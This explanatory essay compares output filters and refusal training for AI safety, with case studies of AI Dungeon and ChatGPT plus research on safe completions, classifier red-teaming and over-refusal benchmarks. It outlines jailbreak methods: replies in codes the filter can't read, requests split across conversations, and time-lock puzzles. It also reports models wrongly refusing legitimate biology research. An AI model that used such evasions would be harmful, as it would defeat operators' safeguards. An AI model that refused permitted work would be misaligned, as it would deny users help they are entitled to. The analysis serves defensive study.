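AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model continues the story after each player move. In 2021, its developer, Latitude, was using OpenAI's GPT-3. That April, OpenAI discovered that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and asked Latitude to act, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April without telling players, Utah Business reported.

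The filter flagged many innocent stories. Players told Wired that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and another in which a player acting as a mother couldn't hug her children goodbye. Players also posted examples that the filter should have flagged but didn't. A filter that often makes both mistakes needs a better classifier, since changing the threshold can't fix both.

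Latitude also banned players automatically, and it admits in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that some lost their accounts over text they hadn't written. The company had trained the game's model on data that included unsafe content, and it says OpenAI's base model contained some as well. According to Wired, players had noticed in the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

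Latitude could have found the false blocks by running the filter silently on a sample of existing stories for a few days and having people review what it would have blocked. Sorting the results by topic would have shown the false blocks involving families and numbers that look like ages. For the bans, the company needed a record of whether the player or the model had written each flagged passage, and a count of how often innocent openings led the model to prohibited text.

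It also needed a false-block rate per player. If a filter wrongly flags one move in 1,000, someone who makes 100 moves a day has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag each day and a 95% chance over a month. A rule that bans players after one flag would therefore remove almost every regular player within a month, even those who did nothing wrong.

Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021, after players objected to the invasion of privacy. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, under a new agreement Latitude sent requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to its own models instead of blocking them, which slowed the game for those players. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes a later design that generates several continuations for each move, so that if one fails the filter, another can replace it. If they all fail, the player gets a message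 with ways to continue the story and is not penalized.

### ChatGPT and David Mayer, 2024

David Mayer was one of the names that made ChatGPT stop partway through an answer with an error and erase the text already on the screen. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and later called the block a mistake, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). The Independent reported that several other names still ended the reply after OpenAI fixed this one.

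At least one of the other blocks probably began as a fix for a real problem. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica reporters first found ChatGPT stopping at his name in mid-2023, according to *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). That was more than a year before the block on David Mayer's name became widely known. A filter that blocked only the false claim would have let ChatGPT discuss the mayor and anyone who shares his name.

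The mistake would hardly have changed the overall false-block rate. If one reply in a million contains the name, blocking all of them adds 0.0001 percentage points. But for people who need the name, such as a teacher with a David Mayer in the class, the failure rate is 100%. OpenAI could have found the fault by counting unanswered requests separately for each entry on the blocklist. It could also have tested every entry before release with a few harmless sentences, such as "David Mayer is bringing the cake".

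The test would have had to go through ChatGPT itself. Ars Technica found that the same names caused no trouble in OpenAI's developer interface, so an automated test run there would have passed every name.

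## Dividing the work between filtering and training

A better filter won't fix every failure that a whole-system test uncovers. Some users get nothing because the model keeps producing prohibited content and the filter correctly blocks it. To help those users, the model has to be trained to produce such content less often. A trained model will still produce it occasionally, so a filter is needed to catch what remains. A company that trains its own model can choose how much to rely on each, while an operator who rents a model still needs to know how much prohibited content the supplier's training already prevents.

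### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training on a huge collection of text, a language model will continue almost anything, including text an operator would prohibit. Developers then train it to refuse, usually by combining methods.

In training, the developer first collects example requests, writes a good reply to each, and adjusts the model's weights to make every token of the reply more likely. For a request for help with card fraud, the reply might be a short, polite refusal. The model learns the form of a refusal quickly, but no set of examples covers every request, so the model has to generalize from the ones it was given.

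In preference training, people or another AI model compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much a judge would like a reply. The language model then writes many replies, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs.

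A model can also learn to reason over the written policy. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, summarize how OpenAI did this for its reasoning models o1 and o3:

1. OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a request and tells a reasoning model to consult it before answering.
2. It records the model's reasoning and its answer.
3. Another model, which also has the policy, discards the unsafe answers.
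4. OpenAI trains on the original request, without the policy, paired with the recorded reasoning and answer.

The finished model can then apply the policy from memory.

None of these methods reduces the probability of a prohibited reply to zero. Reinforcement learning has particular trouble with rare failures, because it can penalize only the replies that the model writes during training. If a request produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 draws and training draws 16 replies to it, there is a 99.8% chance that none is harmful. Training on similar requests may still lower the rate, but some harmful replies will probably remain, and Angell and colleagues found them in models trained this way.

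### Partial answers instead of refusals

Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models to either comply with a request or refuse it outright. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. o3 answered in full the request that reads like an engineering exercise, but refused the other, which is a little blunter. Its training had taught it to judge the user's intent, although the information would have been equally useful to a malicious person in both cases.

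For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two:

reward = h × s

Invented scores for a question about how car thieves work show the effect:

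| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Overview with one usable detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Overview of well-known methods | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

A bare refusal is safe but earns little reward, so training pushes the model toward the most useful reply that the policy allows. OpenAI also had to rewrite the policy. Decisions used to depend on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depend on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. If the user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

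To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the kind of safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had another model grade four replies to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. But human reviewers, who compared replies to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy, also found the safe-completion version more helpful. They favored it on 53% of comparisons and the other version on 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the other version.

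The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so this comparison is rougher than the controlled test. In the controlled test, the new version failed slightly more often in one category, malicious prompts about illegal activity.

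*ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction, keeping the model's decision to refuse but steering the wording toward an explanation and constructive alternatives. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues) found that nine of 18 leading models often gave partial answers to sensitive biology questions, with caveats and omissions.

### Context and the quality of the reply

A trained model receives the whole conversation, including the operator's instructions and anything the user has said about their purpose. It can therefore apply a rule about stated intent, such as OpenAI's, which an output filter can't do if it receives only the reply. But context can also mislead the model. In the fireworks example, a filter that read only o3's full answer would have made the same decision however the user had worded the request.

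Giving the filter the request as well closes much of this gap. When Cunningham and colleagues did so, testers found only one attack that got all eight target questions answered, after 100 hours of work, whereas they had found four against the older pair of classifiers, after 27 hours on average. The counts are small, and the older pair faced about three times as many attempts.

Training has a clear advantage when a request is declined, because the model can write a useful partial answer, while a filter can only withhold the output and leave the surrounding program to respond to the user. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the safety checker for the image model Stable Diffusion replaces a blocked picture with a black one, which doesn't help someone who merely worded a prompt carelessly. The paper's alternative detects unsafe prompts and modifies their encoded form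 so that the model draws a safe picture of whatever was harmless in the request.

Filters have the advantage of not altering the outputs they release. Changing an image model's weights to remove unsafe concepts can also damage harmless pictures. Qi and colleagues give an example in which such methods distort the picture for the prompt "There is a woman walking the sidewalk". Image models seem to store related concepts together, so weakening a model's concept of nudity may also weaken its concepts of bodies or bedrooms.

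### Revision and running cost

An operator can change a threshold or a list entry within minutes. Retraining a classifier on a new rule takes longer, several weeks in the case of Fable 5's biology filter, but leaves the language model unchanged. Retraining the language model can alter its behavior on unrelated subjects, so the developer has to test everything again. An operator who rents the model has to wait for the supplier to retrain it. Sharma and colleagues consider quick revision an important advantage of their classifiers, since they can extend the written rule when a new attack appears. But they made no changes during their public test, so it doesn't show how quickly they could revise the classifiers.

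A filter adds computation to every output, and the amount depends on its design. Anthropic's 2025 system added almost a quarter, and its successor added about 1%. Refusal training takes a lot of computation once, then adds little or none per request, unless the model reasons over its policy before answering. A model that writes 100 tokens about the policy before a 500-token answer generates 20% more text, though only on requests that call for this reasoning. A refusal also takes less computation than a block, because the model stops after a sentence or two, whereas a filter may discard a complete 500-token draft and then have the program generate another.

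### Wrongful refusals

Refusal training can make a model too cautious, and current models vary widely in how cautious they are. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts about designing proteins, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same task with different targets: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen. All the prompts describe legitimate research. The researchers gave 19 models each prompt five times, and overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

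Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest refusal rate. Only a third of the prompts concerned ordinary human proteins, and Kimi must have refused at least about 84% of these to reach that rate, even if it refused all the others. A refusal like this can stop a whole automated research job, because the later steps depend on the missing answer.

A low refusal rate can mean that a model answers prompts it should refuse. On a separate set of 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse, three models refused only 1.3% of the time. Weidener and colleagues therefore also subtract the refusal rate for the ordinary proteins from the rate for the most sensitive targets. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusals. The measure treats refusing the sensitive prompts as correct, which a vaccine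 researcher might dispute.

These rates combine trained refusals with blocks by the provider's filter, because Weidener and colleagues counted both as refusals. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% had the same recorded reason, which suggests a few standard messages rather than a fresh judgment each time. The researchers also varied the system prompt for five models. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A separate filter should be less sensitive to the system prompt than a trained tendency is, so a builder could vary the prompt to find out whether a rented model's refusals come from training or a filter.

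OpenAI's test of the image generator in GPT-4o separates the effects of the layers better. Wrong refusals more than doubled when the chat model could refuse as well as the filters. But filters can be just as overcautious. The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and an improved version covering the same subject matter still refused about 1.74%, far more than the later two-stage filter. None of these results is directly comparable with *RefusalBench*, where every prompt is about biology. Together they suggest that wrongful refusals depend less on the choice of method than on how carefully the developer defines what to block and tests both what should be blocked and what should be allowed.

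### Cleaning the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning to make prohibited content, instead of teaching it to refuse. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that their classifier flagged as unsafe and trained an image model on the remaining 7.85 million. On their mostly adversarial test, 16.6% of the model's images were still unsafe, compared with 20.6% for a model trained on the unfiltered collection.

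To check whether unsafe images missed by the classifier explained this result, Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four different classifiers all labeled safe. That removed another 14.7% of the collection, but the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. Using real photographs instead of computer-generated images raised the rate to 23.1%. The researchers conclude that the model can combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful picture. For example, a model that has learned to draw knives, people and red paint separately may be able to draw a stabbing.

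Replacing the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, with one trained for safety lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. The exact percentages depend on the classifier, with rates for the cleaned model ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four used, but all four showed that cleaning helped.

Later fine-tuning also removed part of the benefit. Developers often fine-tune an image model on a small set of attractive pictures to improve its style. When Friedrich and colleagues did this to the cleaned model, using pictures that all four classifiers considered entirely safe, its unsafe rate rose by 8.7 percentage points, to 25.3%. The fine-tuning may have made the model better at realistic pictures of every kind, including unsafe ones. The cleaned model was still safer than the one trained on the most unsafe images, but the gap shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. Developers should therefore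 repeat the safety tests after any fine-tuning, even if the new data seem safe.

Cleaning the training data is still worth doing, because it didn't measurably affect picture quality. It works best for content that a model must have seen to draw well. Nudity and sexual content in generated images rose and fell clearly with the share of unsafe training images. Hate and self-harm didn't, perhaps because they depend more on what a scene means than on what is in it.

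### When the weights are public

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't force anyone to run a filter with them, but the effects of training and data cleaning are part of the weights. Friedrich and colleagues therefore consider training the more durable protection for open models.

It's more durable but not permanent. Their own fine-tuning experiment shows that a model can become less safe by accident, and someone who is trying to weaken it can do more, as Angell and colleagues did when they made open models less likely to refuse. Open image models don't seem to be getting safer either. Across 17 released between October 2022 and early 2026, the share of unsafe pictures on the same test rose by about six percentage points a year. This trend doesn't prove that developers have become less careful, because the newer models are also more capable and their developers may define unsafe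 content more narrowly than the test does.

### The closest direct comparison

Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without filters on the same 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, all on one dangerous subject. When the model had only its training to protect it, 86% of the attempts succeeded. Adding an input classifier and an output classifier reduced the success rate to 4.4%.

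This is strong evidence for adding filters to a trained model, but it doesn't show how much the output filter contributed, because the two classifiers worked together. The test also understates how well training works. The researchers kept a prompt only if it worked on a model without safety training, and the prompts included many of the most effective attacks known at the time. The test left out plain requests for dangerous information, most of which refusal training stops.

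A smaller test in the same research added the layers one at a time. It used a random sample of the prompts that paid testers had written while attacking an earlier version of the system:

| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

In this test, the output classifier stopped three quarters of the attempts that had got past everything else. It might have stopped a larger share on its own, since the input classifier had already removed the easier cases. The starting rate was probably low because testers disguised their questions so heavily that even an unprotected model gave no useful answer. The classifiers came from the first prototype, which was too cautious for any operator to use at that setting.

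In the same testing, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. As a result, one tester appeared to have found an attack that worked on every question.

For images, Meng and colleagues compared an output filter with changes to the model, using a set of prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures. The figures are the shares of pictures judged unsafe:

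| Safeguard | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 32% | 27% | 27% |
| Output filter | 8% | 28% | 24% | 21% |
| Newer version trained on filtered images | 15% | 27% | 27% | 24% |
| Weights edited (ESD) | 10% | 26% | 20% | 20% |
| Weights edited (SafeGen) | 7% | 13% | 10% | 11% |

The filter removed about two thirds of the sexual pictures but did little about violence or self-harm, so the overall average mainly reflects how much of the test was not sexual content. The base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, dates from 2022, and current models and filters may behave differently. The paper also promotes its own method, an added module that corrects the picture during generation, which reached 7%.

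### Whether a filter can catch everything

In Anthropic's public test of its classifiers in February 2025, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A better classifier might have stopped all four. But some researchers argue that no filter can stop every such attack.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) first argue that no filter against malicious code can be right about all code. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a prohibited way. They admit that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but judging what a program will do is also hard in practice, as makers of antivirus software know.

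Their second argument covers text of limited length:

1. The user tells the model to write its reply in a reversible code that the filter doesn't know.
2. A prohibited text in code is still prohibited, because the user can decode it.
3. For any harmless-looking text, such as a soup recipe, there is some code that would turn a prohibited text into exactly those words.
4. A filter that must never release a prohibited text would therefore have to block the soup recipe, and everything else.

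This assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that language models often can't, although one that can run programs might. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much worse a model's answers get when an attacker hides the conversation from the filter. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and to 49% with another. An attacker may thus get a worse answer, but the difference between the two scores suggests that other attacks could lower it less. A filter that reads the request can also look for instructions to use a code, and an operator can block unreadable text. That will block some harmless puzzles, but ordinary text such as soup recipes can still get through.

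Glukhov and colleagues also describe users who split a prohibited request into harmless parts, ask for each in a separate conversation, and combine the answers themselves. Training has the same problem, because a well-trained model will answer harmless questions. The one complete solution they suggest is to release only outputs from a list approved in advance. A bank could do this for a chatbot that chooses among 500 prepared answers, but elsewhere the model would lose most of its usefulness.

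In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proofs use time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message so that locking it takes little work but opening it takes a long chain of calculations. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. A harmful request inside such a puzzle looks innocent to a filter that doesn't have time to open it, but the slower, more powerful model opens it and complies.

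Ball and colleagues show that for any model, there is another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient output filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof requires a standard of harm that is itself hard to apply. They say that where harm is easy to recognize, an output filter is trivial to build.

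Both proofs assume that time-lock puzzles are secure and that someone has an untrustworthy model of the right kind. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them, as in a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that stole more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter is complete. But the proofs don't estimate how often a filter will fail with an ordinary model, and they have little bearing on accidents. When someone asks for a picnic and gets a nude, no secret code hides the nudity from the filter.

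The theorems also concern filters outside the model, so they don't directly cover probes that read its activations. They also don't show that training succeeds where filters fail. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that training usually makes harmful outputs less likely without removing them, so a limited filter on a trained model will still let some through. In their experiments, more filtering lowered the share of harmful outputs for every model, but the share leveled off above zero. The evidence is weak because they identified harmful replies by keywords. A refusal that repeats a dangerous word could count as harmful, and no amount of filtering would bring such a count to zero.

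### When both layers miss the same things

If no single layer is complete, using both training and a filter seems an obvious answer. Suppose training leaves prohibited content in 1% of replies to risky requests, and tests show that the filter misses 5% of prohibited content. If the two kinds of failure are independent, prohibited content gets through in 5% of 1% of these replies, which is 0.05%, or 500 in a million.

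The catch is that the 5% may come from a test on the wrong outputs. Suppose some prohibited replies are obvious and others subtle, and that the filter catches all the obvious ones but only half the subtle ones. Without refusal training, a million risky requests produce 90,000 obvious and 10,000 subtle prohibited replies. Training removes nearly all the obvious ones but only a fifth of the subtle ones:

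| Safeguards | Obvious replies produced | Subtle replies produced | Prohibited replies that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Filter only | 90,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Training only | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Both | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

The filter misses 5,000 of the untrained model's 100,000 prohibited replies, the advertised 5%. It misses 4,000 of the trained model's 10,000, or 40%. Prohibited replies that get through therefore make up 0.4% of all the trained model's replies, eight times the share that simple multiplication gives. Training cuts the number of prohibited replies the model produces by 90%, but the number that reach users by only 20%.

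An operator can find out which case applies by testing the filter on the trained model's own failures. Fifty prohibited replies are enough, because a filter that misses 5% will let through two or three of them, and one that misses 40% will let through about 20. If 1% of replies to risky requests are prohibited, collecting 50 takes about 5,000 requests. The operator should also use the measured miss rate to calculate the retry cap, since a cap based on 5% would allow too many retries if the filter misses more than that.

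The Anthropic tests don't show how large the overlap usually is. In the test with 10,000 prompts, the two classifiers together missed about 5% of the attempts that had got past the training (4.4 out of 86). But the training had stopped so few of these prompts that the remaining ones could hardly have been much harder for the filters than the full set.

The remedy is to make the layers fail in different ways. If the same AI model labels the examples for both the refusal training and the filter, its mistakes will end up in both. Using different training data or a different kind of detector should reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier picked up partly different signs of harm, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

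Safe completions may be harder for a filter to classify than plain refusals. A refusal is easy to recognize as harmless, but a careful overview of a dangerous subject shares much of its vocabulary with a prohibited answer. A developer who switches from refusals to partial answers should retrain the filter on the new replies and measure the false-block rate again.

### Matching the method to the content

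How well each method works depends on whether the harm is visible in the output and on how much the right answer depends on the user:

| Content | Main safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children, realistic nudes of real people | Strict output filter, plus cleaned training data | The picture is unacceptable whatever the user intended |
| Long copied passages | Matching filter | The program can compare the output with the original |
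| Phone numbers and other private details | Output filter, then a rewrite | The fault is easy to find and to remove |
| Self-harm, medical and legal questions | Training | The user needs a careful answer, and a block could do harm |
| Hate and harassment | Training, plus a filter for the plainest cases | The same words can be an insult, a quotation or a news report |
| Weapons and serious cyberattacks | Both, with a filter that reads the request and the reply | One detailed answer could do great harm, but many questions are legitimate |

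Each row lists the main method, but most services will also need some of the other. For example, training an image model to avoid nudity saves many people from being blocked, even if the operator relies on the filter to stop the pictures it most needs to stop.

The division can also change over time. When an operator discovers a new kind of failure, a filter is usually the quickest way to stop it. The developer can then use the blocked outputs to decide what the next round of training should correct. Once the new model rarely produces that content, the operator can consider loosening the filter if a test on the model's remaining failures supports it. A developer who plans to publish the weights can't filter first and train later, and has to finish the safety training before release.
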